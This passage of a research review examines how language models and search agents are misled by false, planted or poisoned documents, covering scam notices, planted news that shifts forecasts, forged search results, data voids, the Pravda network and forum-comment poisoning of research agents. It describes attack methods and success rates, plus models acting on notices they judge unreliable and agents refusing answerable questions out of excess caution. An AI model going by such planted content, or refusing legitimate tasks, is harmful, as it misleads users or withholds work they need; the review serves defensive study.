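Yu and colleagues also report that the gap widens as models grow. By the automated count, the rate of dangerous advice rose from 55 per cent in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 94 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter version. Part of this increase may come from the scoring, because the largest model was assessed by a different judge, which was the harshest of the three on the replies checked by hand. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini almost never gave dangerous advice under the ordinary prompt. The trend may therefore be specific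 to one family of models, and it doesn't show that stronger models in general are worse at acting on their doubts.

Yu and colleagues looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-7B. From the model's internal state in the third turn, a simple classifier could predict whether its later advice would be dangerous with 64.5 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50 per cent. They take this as a sign that the model represents the danger but fails to use that information. But the prediction worked best at the earliest layer, so the classifier may have picked up on the wording of the conversation instead. They accept that this evidence is only correlational.

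### Acting on notices that a model distrusts

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured doubt and action more directly in *Beyond Belief*. They asked five models to rate a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, a user then asked the model to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, web forms, messages and calendars. The researchers wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a legitimate one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for payments or login details, as familiar scams do, and 117 gave false schedules, locations or procedures.

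The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action, and how often it completed the legitimate task:

| Model | Harmful: no rating | Harmful: rating first | Harmful: rated 3 or lower | Harmful: forewarning | Legitimate: no forewarning | Legitimate: forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
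| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Four of the models were more likely to act on notices they rated as more credible, but the ratings made little difference. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which showed the largest effect, acted on 63 per cent of the notices it rated as having low credibility, compared with 75 per cent of all the false notices. Obvious signs of a scam lowered the ratings but did not reliably prevent the harmful action.

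Asking for a credibility rating also changed the behaviour that Kanaan and colleagues wanted to measure. Harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average without the rating step. A test that begins by asking about credibility therefore makes a model look safer than it would be in ordinary use, where few users ask. Repeating a model's rating back to it before it acted reduced harmful actions further in four of the models. In Gemma 2 9B, they fell from 83 to 56 per cent, even though the rating was already in the conversation. A model's stated doubt may have little influence unless the prompt repeats it just before the model acts.

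These results show that a low credibility rating is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse to act. They don't show that the models believed the notices. A user had explicitly asked for each action, so the models may have been following instructions whether or not they believed the notice. When the researchers removed the direct request, both harmful and legitimate actions became less common. The experiment also doesn't test whether a document can override a correct memory, because the organisations were fictional and the models had no knowledge of them. The models also didn't retrieve the notices themselves.

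A short forewarning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, and longer warnings with worked examples did no better in the main test. The accompanying drop in completed legitimate tasks varied widely. In Gemma 2 27B, harmful actions fell by 20 points and completion of legitimate tasks fell by seven. Gemini 3.6 Flash became the safest of the five but completed only about half of the legitimate tasks, which means much of its caution was indiscriminate.

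Kanaan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones. After this training, both models acted less often on a separate set of attacks adapted from fact-checking archives and scam text messages. The protection was weaker when nobody asked for a credibility rating first, and in Llama it varied from one training run to the next.

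## How models weigh several documents that disagree

In Kanaan and colleagues' test, the model saw each false notice alone, so it could judge the notice only by its contents. A system that retrieves several documents can also compare them. If four match reports name Spain as world champion and a fifth names Brazil, most readers would reject the fifth, which is reasonable if the four reports are independent. But someone who can plant one false page can often plant four, which may give the false answer a majority.

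### Independent sources and copies

One document corroborates another if it gives another reason to accept the same claim. That reason is stronger if the documents are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make the same error more likely in the other. Two reporters who watched the same match from different seats are independent, but two websites that reprint one news agency's report share any mistake the agency made.

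Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. For independent reports it takes this form:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Each likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of seeing the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader has no idea whether Spain or Brazil won, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Each reporter names the true winner 80 per cent of the time and the other team 20 per cent of the time, so a report that names Spain has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Five independent reports that name Spain multiply the odds by 4^5, or 1,024. Now suppose that one reporter wrote the story and four websites copied it. If each website always repeats a true story but notices and drops a false one 10 per cent of the time, each copy has a likelihood ratio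 of only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11.

| Evidence that Spain won | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One report and four copies, with no checking | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One report and four copies, with slight checking | 6.1 to 1 | 86% |
| Five independent reports | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

Five pages from one attacker are even weaker evidence than five copies of an honest report. The attacker would publish them whichever team had won, so they leave the odds at 1 to 1. A reader who mistook them for five independent reports would become almost certain of something false. A model has only the text in its context, so it has to infer from wording, citations and dates whether two documents share an origin.

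### How many documents agree

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, gave Llama 2 7B varying ratios of truthful to misleading documents. The model tended to favour the answer that more documents supported, which they call majority rule. They varied the ratio for only this one small model and present the result as a graph without giving the numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

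They also gave eight models equal numbers of truthful and misleading documents, and the models reproduced less of the correct answer. On Natural Questions, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply fell from 71.0 to 41.8 per cent for FLAN-UL2, the most affected model, and from 72.0 to 61.1 per cent for ChatGPT, the least affected. Five of the eight models drew more of their wording from the misleading documents than from the truthful ones. The preference for model-written text that Tan and colleagues found may explain why, since ChatGPT had written the misleading documents and the truthful ones came from Wikipedia.

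These experiments don't show whether models discount copies. When nothing contradicts a document, repeating it makes little difference. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) tested models with up to five copies of one document. Correctness mostly stayed the same, though it rose by three to four percentage points in a one-billion-parameter model given two or three copies and fell by a similar amount in a three-billion-parameter model given five. Paraphrased copies had little more effect than exact ones. In *CUE-R* (2026), which tested Qwen3 8B on 60 HotpotQA questions, duplicating a passage changed whether the answer was correct in at most 6.7 per cent of cases.

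Repetition matters more when two claims compete. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory statements from different sources. The models tended to prefer the more credible source, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. By the arithmetic above, repeating a claim without any new checking should not make a model more likely to accept it.

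### Planted news and forecasts

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured how the number of planted articles affects a forecast. They used 500 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known by the time of the study, two-thirds of them from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model searched an archive of 17.4 million news articles, limited to the 60 days before the forecast date. It rated the articles it found for relevance, summarised the most relevant and gave a probability five times. The system used the median as its forecast.

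The planted articles were fluent news stories written by a small language model, all supporting the same outcome. With Qwen2.5-7B as the forecaster and "yes" as the target, one article pushed 56 per cent of the forecasts that had been below 0.5 above it. The share was 70 per cent with three articles, 74 per cent with five and 89 per cent with ten. The average probability rose by 0.13 with one article and by 0.27 with ten, so the first article raised it about as much as the next nine together. In one case, five articles raised the forecast that Nice would win the French football league from 0.25 to 0.85, when the betting market probability was 0.01.

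The false claims did not cause all of this movement. Five balanced articles about the same subject pushed 30 per cent of the low forecasts over the threshold, and running the system again with no new articles flipped 12 per cent of forecasts. For five planted articles, Lu and Zhang subtract the effect of the balanced ones, which leaves 44 of the 74 percentage points. They report no such correction for a single planted article, so 56 per cent probably overstates its effect.

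The share of the evidence that was false seems to have mattered more than the number of false articles. Lu and Zhang tested a stricter version of the forecaster, which kept at most five articles instead of ten. It was more accurate without an attack, but five planted articles shifted its forecasts more, by 0.22 instead of 0.18 after correction. The model rated planted articles as more relevant than genuine news (an average of 5.8 compared with 3.4, on a scale of 1 to 6), so the stricter filter removed genuine articles at a higher rate. Planted articles filled 3.7 of five places in the stricter version and 4.1 of ten in the original.

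All the forecasters used models with seven or eight billion parameters, and they forecast badly even without an attack. Answering every question with 15 per cent, the share that turned out "yes", would have produced a smaller average squared error than any of them did. The average forecast also rose with the number of genuine news articles retrieved, from 20 per cent with none to 46 per cent with three to five. These models seem to have treated almost any relevant article as strong evidence, which a better forecaster might not do.

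The number of false documents mattered less in a test with much larger models. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. The seven systems tested included open agents powered by three models, among them DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. One false document raised the share of reports that endorsed its conclusion from zero to an average of 54.7 per cent. Further documents did not consistently increase that share, perhaps because one was often enough to persuade the agent.

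### People and the majority answer

People also count documents. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), researchers ran 1,510 factual questions through Google and paid people to read up to ten results for each. The annotators found more than one answer in the results for about a quarter of the questions. When they chose among conflicting answers, they most often said they did so because more results supported their choice. They also relied on the websites' reputations and their own knowledge.

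That rate is higher than expected, given Augenstein's report that direct conflicts are rare in retrieved text. Liu and colleagues defined conflict broadly, counting results as conflicting whenever a reader would take different answers from them, even if no sentence contradicted another. One annotator judged each question, and agreement with an expert on whether there was a conflict was only moderate (a kappa of 0.615 on 50 questions).

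Telling models to take a majority vote gave no consistent benefit, perhaps partly because only 29 per cent of the questions with conflicting results had an answer that at least half the results supported. On questions with conflicting results, the instruction lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 42.5 to 40.6 per cent for GPT-4o mini, but raised it from 35.8 to 37.7 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 42.5 to 44.9 per cent for Phi-3 Medium. (The results tables call the first model GPT-4o, but the experiment's description names the mini version.) Without the instruction, all three models did 9 to 17 percentage points worse when results conflicted than when they agreed.

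### One false article at the top of the results

A search engine also ranks its results, and a model may treat a high rank as a sign of reliability. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested search agents, which issue their own searches and choose what to read. The agents searched a small imitation of the internet in which a false article ranked first.

Researchers had GPT-5 invent four worlds with their own companies, court cases and research, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The worlds contained 15,476 articles on 77 websites, of which 43 per cent were unreliable by design. As a further check, GPT-5 tried each question four times without any documents, and the researchers dropped those it got right at least twice, leaving 587. No article contained a complete answer, so an agent always had to combine several.

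An agent could search and open full articles for up to 100 rounds of tool use. Each search returned ten titles with short extracts. In half of the trials, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search's results. It gave precise but invented details, such as statistics or the name of a study. An agent could have identified the false claims by looking for corroboration, because they typically had a single source, while several independent articles supported the true claims.

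Each model attempted every question ten times under both conditions:

| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it in first place | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, failed almost every question with or without the false article. GPT-5's accuracy fell by the most percentage points, but mainly because it answered more questions correctly without the false article.

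The false article hardly changed how the agents searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without it and 6.61 with it. Many wrong answers came after only one or two calls, but more searching didn't guarantee a right answer. GPT-5 once made 162 calls while trying to reconstruct a regulatory timeline and still put the events in the wrong order. The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so a user would have had little warning.

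People who used the same search tool answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly without the false article and 93 per cent with it. They didn't know which condition they were in. The questions were a small sample from one world, which the participants knew was invented, so Shah and Ozgur present the result as proof that the questions were answerable, not as a general comparison of people with models.

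The agents also worked under a plain prompt that included no instruction to check sources, and they had no separate verification step. All six models came from OpenAI, and the newest, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. A newer model or a system built to check its sources could do considerably better.

### Whether rank caused the failures

Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that the agents were anchored to the top result, giving it more weight because it came first, but they never tested the same false article at a lower rank. The article might have done as much damage in fifth place, because it was written for the question's topic and full of specific details, and earlier experiments found that both qualities make a document more persuasive. Shah and Ozgur also say that testing the top position gives a lower bound on vulnerability, but if rank matters at all, that position should be the most damaging.

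In Lu and Zhang's study, five planted articles raised the forecast by 0.26 when one of them came first in the results, but by only 0.08 when the best-placed one ranked between seventh and twentieth. Rank may explain this difference, but so could relevance, because the researchers didn't assign the ranks. An article ranks high because it resembles the question, and the articles that resembled the question most also moved the forecast most.

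Zhu and colleagues assigned the ranks themselves and found that rank had almost no effect. Agents endorsed the false conclusion in 66.2 per cent of reports when the false documents were at the front of the search results, 65.5 per cent when they were spread out and 64.5 per cent when they were at the back. The rate varied by no more than six percentage points for any combination of agent and model. This is a better test of rank than Shah and Ozgur's, and it suggests that the content of the false article caused much of the harm in their worlds. It doesn't rule out anchoring in those worlds, because an agent that collects material for a long report may use many results, while one that needs a short answer can stop after the first.

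A document's search rank is also different from its position in the prompt, and the evidence on how position matters is mixed. *RAG-Stress* (2026) found signs that two models with eight billion parameters relied most on an altered passage when it came last. In *CUE-R*, a duplicate passage had a larger effect on how Qwen3 8B used its evidence when the duplicate came first than when it came last, though the answers barely changed. Attackers can't count on one position working for every system, and reordering the documents won't make a system safe.

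### Whether the publisher's name matters

A reader who can't tell whether two documents are independent can still consider who published them. Lu and Zhang gave the same planted articles three kinds of publisher label. The forecasts rose by 0.215 when the labels named major news agencies, 0.212 for obscure websites and 0.214 for the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. They conclude that the forecaster ignores the source of its information.

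Schuster and colleagues found clear preferences between sources, however. To keep memory out of the test, they used fictional people, places and organisations. Each question showed the model two tables that differed in one value, such as a person's date of birth, and asked which value was right. They compared the model's answers with and without source labels on the tables:

source preference = P(*A* | tables with sources) − P(*A* | tables without sources)

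Here P(*A*) is the probability the model gives to the value in table *A*. Suppose this probability is 0.50 when neither table has a source, and 0.65 when table *A* comes from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The preference for the agency is then 0.15. The researchers averaged this difference over 7,440 pairs of tables, and showed each pair in both orders so that any tendency to choose the first table would cancel out.

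All 13 models preferred a value with a named source to one without. Eleven of them preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Personal details such as age, gender or an academic title made little difference.

The difference in tasks probably explains why the two studies disagree. Model size can't, because the 13 models include Qwen2.5-7B, which Lu and Zhang used as their main forecaster. Schuster and colleagues' tables were identical apart from one value, so the source was almost the only reason to choose between them. The news stories offered many other reasons, and their details may have outweighed the model's preference between sources. The forecaster also read summaries of the articles, which may have omitted the publishers' names.

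Labels did affect the larger models in Zhu and colleagues' test. The agents endorsed false conclusions at substantially different rates depending on how authoritative the named institution was and whether the document was written as a research paper, news story, blog or social media post.

A model may also treat the user as a source. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave six older models two nearly identical passages with different answers, one in the user's message and one from a database. The models answered wrongly more often when the false passage came from the user, about three times as often in the most extreme case. The researchers compare this to people's deference to authority, but the user's passage was also part of the question, which may have made it more prominent.

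Giving more weight to publishers would help only if the publisher's name were genuine. Anyone who plants a page can put a news agency's name on it, and a model that trusts the name would be easier to deceive than one that ignores it. Even a genuine reputation doesn't resolve every conflict. When Liu and colleagues gave models only the search results from trusted websites, the models' answers didn't improve.

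### When conflict leads to a refusal

A model that notices a contradiction can also decline to answer. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested search agents and recorded refusals separately from cases where the agent was deceived. They ran five models, including Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1, both released in 2026, on 100 questions from each of three multi-step reasoning datasets. A separate model acted as the attacker, placing a forged document among the search results and revising its approach over three rounds based on what had worked.

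Each attempt could count as one of three outcomes. An answer was correct only if it was right and the forged document hadn't influenced the reasoning. The agent had adopted the forgery if it used the document as valid evidence. It had refused if it couldn't reconcile the forged document with the genuine ones and gave no answer. The table shows the first round on HotpotQA, once without any defence and once after the researchers had described the attacker's current methods to the agent:

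| Model | No attack: correct | No defence: correct | No defence: adopted forgery | No defence: refused | Informed agent: correct | Informed agent: adopted forgery | Informed agent: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 90% | 28% | 48% | 23% | 36% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 20% | 20% | 59% | 22% | 12% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 11% | 24% | 65% | 11% | 7% | 82% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 45% | 8% | 29% | 50% | 1% | 38% |
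| GLM-5.1 | 92% | 30% | 12% | 57% | 82% | 3% | 13% |

Most of the lost accuracy came from refusals. Averaged over all five models and three question sets, undefended agents facing the adapting attacker adopted the forgery 27 per cent of the time and refused 48 per cent of the time. Under AuthChain, the single-document attack from *One Shot Dominance*, the same agents adopted the forgery 51 per cent of the time and refused 5 per cent of the time. The adapting attacker deceived the agents about half as often as AuthChain but did more damage overall, because it also stopped them from using true documents they had found.

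Information about the attacker's methods mostly made the agents more cautious without making their answers more accurate. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted far fewer forgeries but refused to answer more often, and its accuracy stayed at 11 per cent. GLM-5.1 was the exception on HotpotQA, where it recovered most of its accuracy, but it reached only 57 and 49 per cent on the other two question sets.

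Adapting helped the attacker less than the paper's title suggests. The attacker's revisions regained an average of only 2.4 percentage points in adoptions and refusals combined after the first update to the defence, and 4.7 after the second. The agents had also received a full description of the attacker's earlier methods, which a real system wouldn't have.

A refusal is usually less harmful than a false answer, and it is the right response when the evidence gives no reason to prefer either side, but many models answer anyway. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their questions about fictional facts, most of the models still usually picked one of the two values, although they had no grounds for choosing without source labels. Wang and colleagues' agents had the opposite problem. They refused after the forged document appeared, although they could answer most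 of the same questions correctly before.

### Disagreement without falsehood

Documents can also disagree when none of them is false, as with the World Cup reports from 2022 and 2026. Liu and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by using only questions that an earlier dataset had marked as unambiguous, but some seem to have remained. For example, Google's results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album included 2003 and 2011, and the right answer may depend on what counts as an album. Questions beginning with "how" produced conflicting results almost 40 per cent of the time, about twice the rate for "who" questions. Liu and colleagues think this is because "how" questions are more open-ended.

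Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, had a system answer real questions from transplant patients using the handbooks of several institutions. The answer could change with the handbook the system retrieved. When they improved the retrieval, they found far more disagreements than earlier estimates had suggested, though not more serious ones. A system that uses only one handbook would not show patients that the others differ.

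The usual scoring method can't detect this problem because it assumes that each question has one correct answer. Li, Padman and Krishnan instead sort the relationships between sources into five categories. This test shows whether an answer depends on the source, which a patient may need to know even when every handbook is accurate.

Majority rule can give the wrong answer when each document describes its own institution's practice. Suppose a patient's hospital recommends waiting six months before travelling abroad, and the handbooks of five other hospitals recommend a year. Those five handbooks don't show that the patient's hospital is mistaken, even if they were written independently. A system that drops the minority answer as an error would remove the one that applies to the patient.

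## False evidence on the open web

Comparing documents helps only if a search returns at least one that is right. On some subjects the only page is false, and an attacker can choose such a subject. Most poisoning experiments use questions with a well-documented answer, so they don't cover this case.

Evidence about deployed products is also more limited than laboratory evidence. Outsiders can question ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews, but they can't see everything these products retrieved or repeat a question with one page removed. Planting falsehoods on the live web as a test could mislead real readers. The evidence therefore consists mostly of incidents and audits of finished answers, which can show that a failure happens but give poor estimates of how often.

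### When the false page is the only page

A data void is a topic with so little reliable text about it that a few poor sources fill the search results. Golebiewski and Boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, extends the idea to chatbots that search the web.

In a data void, a poisoned document has almost no competition for a place in the top-k because hardly anything else matches the question. The model also has no stored fact that could contradict it, so a rule that keeps the remembered answer when the model is confident, like the one Huang and colleagues tested, would fall back on the document. Outside a data void, the document has to compete with other pages to be retrieved, and then override the model's memory or outweigh the other documents.

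In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that a single article on his personal website, which gets few visitors, could mislead AI systems. In it, he invented a hot-dog-eating contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had been searching for the topic, which made it easy for one page to dominate.

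He had made the subject up, so no earlier page could have contradicted him. A system that checked sources could still have detected that the claim had only one source and that the site's owner had listed himself first.

Germain also invented a group of traffic police officers who were famous for their skill with hula hoops. His interviewer searched for them during the recording, and Google's AI Overview described two of the officers by name. The BBC had already published his story by then, so the publicity had not stopped Google from repeating his false claims.

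A rival, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, wrote about a later contest that she had supposedly won, but the AI (Germain couldn't remember whether it was Google's or ChatGPT) still named Germain as champion. He suspects that his claim appeared on more pages by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking to say that it was false. If he is right, the first false page on a subject has an advantage over later ones, and a correction can add to a claim's apparent support. But this was one attempt, and it could have failed for other reasons.

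These tests prove that the failure is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. False claims about hot dogs are harmless, so the practical risk depends on how many data voids there are on topics where people need advice. Germain reports that some answers about a medical product drew on a fake study a company had put online, and that some financial answers drew on sponsored content. He also mentions an unnamed study in which ChatGPT answered about 44 per cent of requests for the "best" of something by citing a company's own list with that company at the top. Such a list is biased but may still be accurate, so the 44 per cent isn't a rate of successful deception.

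### When better evidence exists

In June 2026, Search Assist, the AI answer feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, reportedly stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, even though there is plenty of reliable text about the US president. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

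The story came from a Reddit group whose members post false information hoping that AI systems will repeat it. The Western Journal's *DuckDuckGo's AI Assistant Claims Trump and Vance Have Died from Rabies*, which relies partly on reporting by the technology site Futurism, describes WKNA49 as satirical. It also quotes the question in a user's screenshot, "When did Trump die of rabies?", which Search Assist answered with the date 7 June.

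The wording of the question probably matters a great deal here. Thousands of pages showed that Trump was alive, but they were about speeches and meetings, and a retriever selects text that resembles the question. Before the hoax, no journalist had a reason to write that the president did not have rabies. There can therefore be a data void for a particular question even when much has been written about its subject. The question also assumed that Trump was dead, and in the health tests described earlier, GPT-4.1 made more mistakes when the user's assumption was wrong, even without any documents.

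A model's memory would have been of limited use, because the president could have died after training ended. CorruptRAG exploits the same weakness. A second search for news about the president would have found better evidence on other current pages. The many Reddit posts added no evidence beyond the first, because they came from people taking part in the same joke.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

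The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda with the help of AI tools. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard saw this as evidence of LLM grooming, the tactic of publishing falsehoods so that they end up in a model's training data or in the search results that chatbots use.

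*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports much lower figures. On 22 April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 through the web pages that ordinary users see. They asked each chatbot every question in English, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, then read all 416 answers. Twenty-one (5 per cent) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a site in the Pravda network.

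The citations depended heavily on the kind of question. The percentages here follow from the study's counts, with 32 answers to each question:

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

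NewsGuard's choice of questions explains some of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. The study that found the lower figure describes those questions as obscure and designed to get past safety filters. But it reused five of them, and even if all 21 false answers had come from those five, the rate for them would have been only 13 per cent. Unless the five were much easier for the chatbots than the rest, something else must also have contributed to the gap.

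One possible explanation is how NewsGuard scored the answers. The same researchers say NewsGuard counted some answers that mentioned a false claim only to label it as disinformation. They also say it published neither its full list of questions nor its coding rules, which makes the answers hard to rescore.

An average over several chatbots can also depend heavily on which ones are included. Gemini confirmed false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers, accounting for 14 of the 21 confirmations across all four chatbots. The other three together confirmed false claims in about 2 per cent of their answers. The companies may also have changed their products in the weeks after NewsGuard's report.

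Both rates are less precise than they look. Repeated answers to one question resemble each other, so 416 answers to 13 questions contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would. The tests were in English and used chatbots from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer chatbots or to languages with fewer reliable sources.

### What the data-void explanation leaves open

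The two sides also disagree about the cause. The researchers who asked the 13 questions argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations in response to all kinds of questions. The citations appeared only in response to narrow questions about poorly covered subjects, such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, so the researchers attribute them to data voids.

This is a good argument against the idea that the network's claims have spread through the models' general knowledge. It is a weaker argument against deliberate manipulation of search results, because publishing stories that no other outlet covers would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. NewsGuard's definition of grooming includes attempts to get into search results, so a data void and a grooming campaign can both help explain the same false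 answer.

Data voids also explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim. Most of the false answers came from Gemini, while nearly all the links came from Copilot. Gemini may have picked up the false claims from other websites or its training data, or it may have invented its answers. The researchers think invention is unlikely, because different chatbots confirmed the same claims and none of them made up web addresses, but they can't rule it out.

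Copilot's citations could mislead readers even when it didn't endorse the false claim. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a falsehood, about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which could leave readers thinking the matter was open.

To settle how often chatbots give false answers, someone would have to run one published set of questions on the same chatbots on the same day and score the answers by both sets of rules. To find the cause, a company could rerun each question with the Pravda network's sites removed from the search results, and again with search turned off. False answers that disappeared when the sites were removed would have come from retrieved Pravda pages, and those that remained with search off would have come from the model's weights.

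Neither test would measure how often users encounter the problem. The researchers think it is rare, because it occurs only when a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. That is plausible for Kremlin propaganda, but it assumes something about what people ask. The companies have records that could be used to check this assumption, and the researchers call on them to release summary data.

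### Retrieved pages and training data

A company can stop a chatbot from retrieving a website by blocking its address, but this doesn't remove claims that the model learned from the site in training. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for evidence that models learn claims this way.

The researchers began with Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. It held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These are a tiny part of the archive, since each monthly release contains roughly two billion items. Developers also filter the archive before they train on it, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model.

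To see what a model had learned, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. This can work with a base model, whereas the training of a chat model tends to hide such memories. They got these results:

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | Not testable: most pages are newer than the model |
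| 2023 article on "biolabs" by the Russian state outlet RT | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Continued almost word for word |
| Site from Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Ordinary pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network | Pages without their text | Not reproduced |
| Press release for a Chinese state broadcaster, circulated through Glassbridge | Readable text | Continued almost word for word |

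DFRLab concludes that state propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT article supports this for at least one model, but there is no such result for the Pravda network, because Llama's knowledge ends in December 2023. The Doppelgänger result also counts against assuming that archived pages end up in a model's memory. Most Glassbridge pages happen to load their text with scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run, so it had saved little more than empty frames.

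A model that can continue an article also won't necessarily repeat the article's claim when someone asks a question. The DFRLab test is closer to Calderon and colleagues' measure of storage than to their measure of recall. It shows that some propaganda can get into a model's weights, but not that chatbots repeat it from there, and it can't establish which route produced the false answers in the 2025 audits.

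### A full experiment on research agents

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), from Cornell Tech, is the most complete test of the retrieval route. It examines whether a few words on a public forum could change the reports of agents that run many searches. An attacker can't predict those searches, but may not need to if different searches keep returning the same pages.

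Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription, through three open systems called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google's search results and wrote with GPT-4o mini. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages the systems retrieved came from platforms where users write the content, most often Reddit. The same pages also came up repeatedly. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

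For the attack, the researchers placed a program between the agent and the search engine. When a search returned a chosen page, the program added about 13 words to the page's short extract, promoting a product or business that doesn't exist. Nobody changed the real page. If the search didn't return it, the agent never saw the added words. The researchers chose the user-written page that each system had retrieved most often for that topic, and recorded whether the report named the fictional product:

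| System | Search returned the page | Report named the product, when returned | Report named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The success rate of 38 to 51 per cent in the abstract covers only the runs in which the search returned the altered page. The rate over all runs, 22 to 37 per cent, is the better estimate of what an attacker could expect.

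More surrounding text gave the agents only modest protection. In another test, they received entire Reddit threads, up to three of which had about 130 words added at the end. The additions made up at most 4 per cent of the retrieved text, yet between 18 and 31 per cent of all reports named the fictional product.

The attack's success also depended on the subject. Among runs that returned the altered extract, a fictional roadside-assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, depending on the system, while a fictional cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were more sceptical of an unknown currency. Questions about weight-loss supplements gave the attacker almost no opportunity, because the agents rarely retrieved the same user-written page twice.

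A larger follow-up used 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements with little or no good evidence behind them. The added text reached Co-STORM in 99 cases, and the system named a non-existent compound in 46 of the 460 reports (10 per cent). The researchers ran this test after moderators of supplement forums described similar attempts there. Those accounts show that people are trying the method, but not how often it works.

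An invented product is in one respect an easy case for an attacker, because models have no prior knowledge of it and a recommendation needn't contradict anything. A report can add an invented restaurant to a list of four real ones without rejecting any of them, but naming Brazil as world champion means rejecting Spain. These rates therefore don't measure how often a forum comment could overturn a well-known fact.

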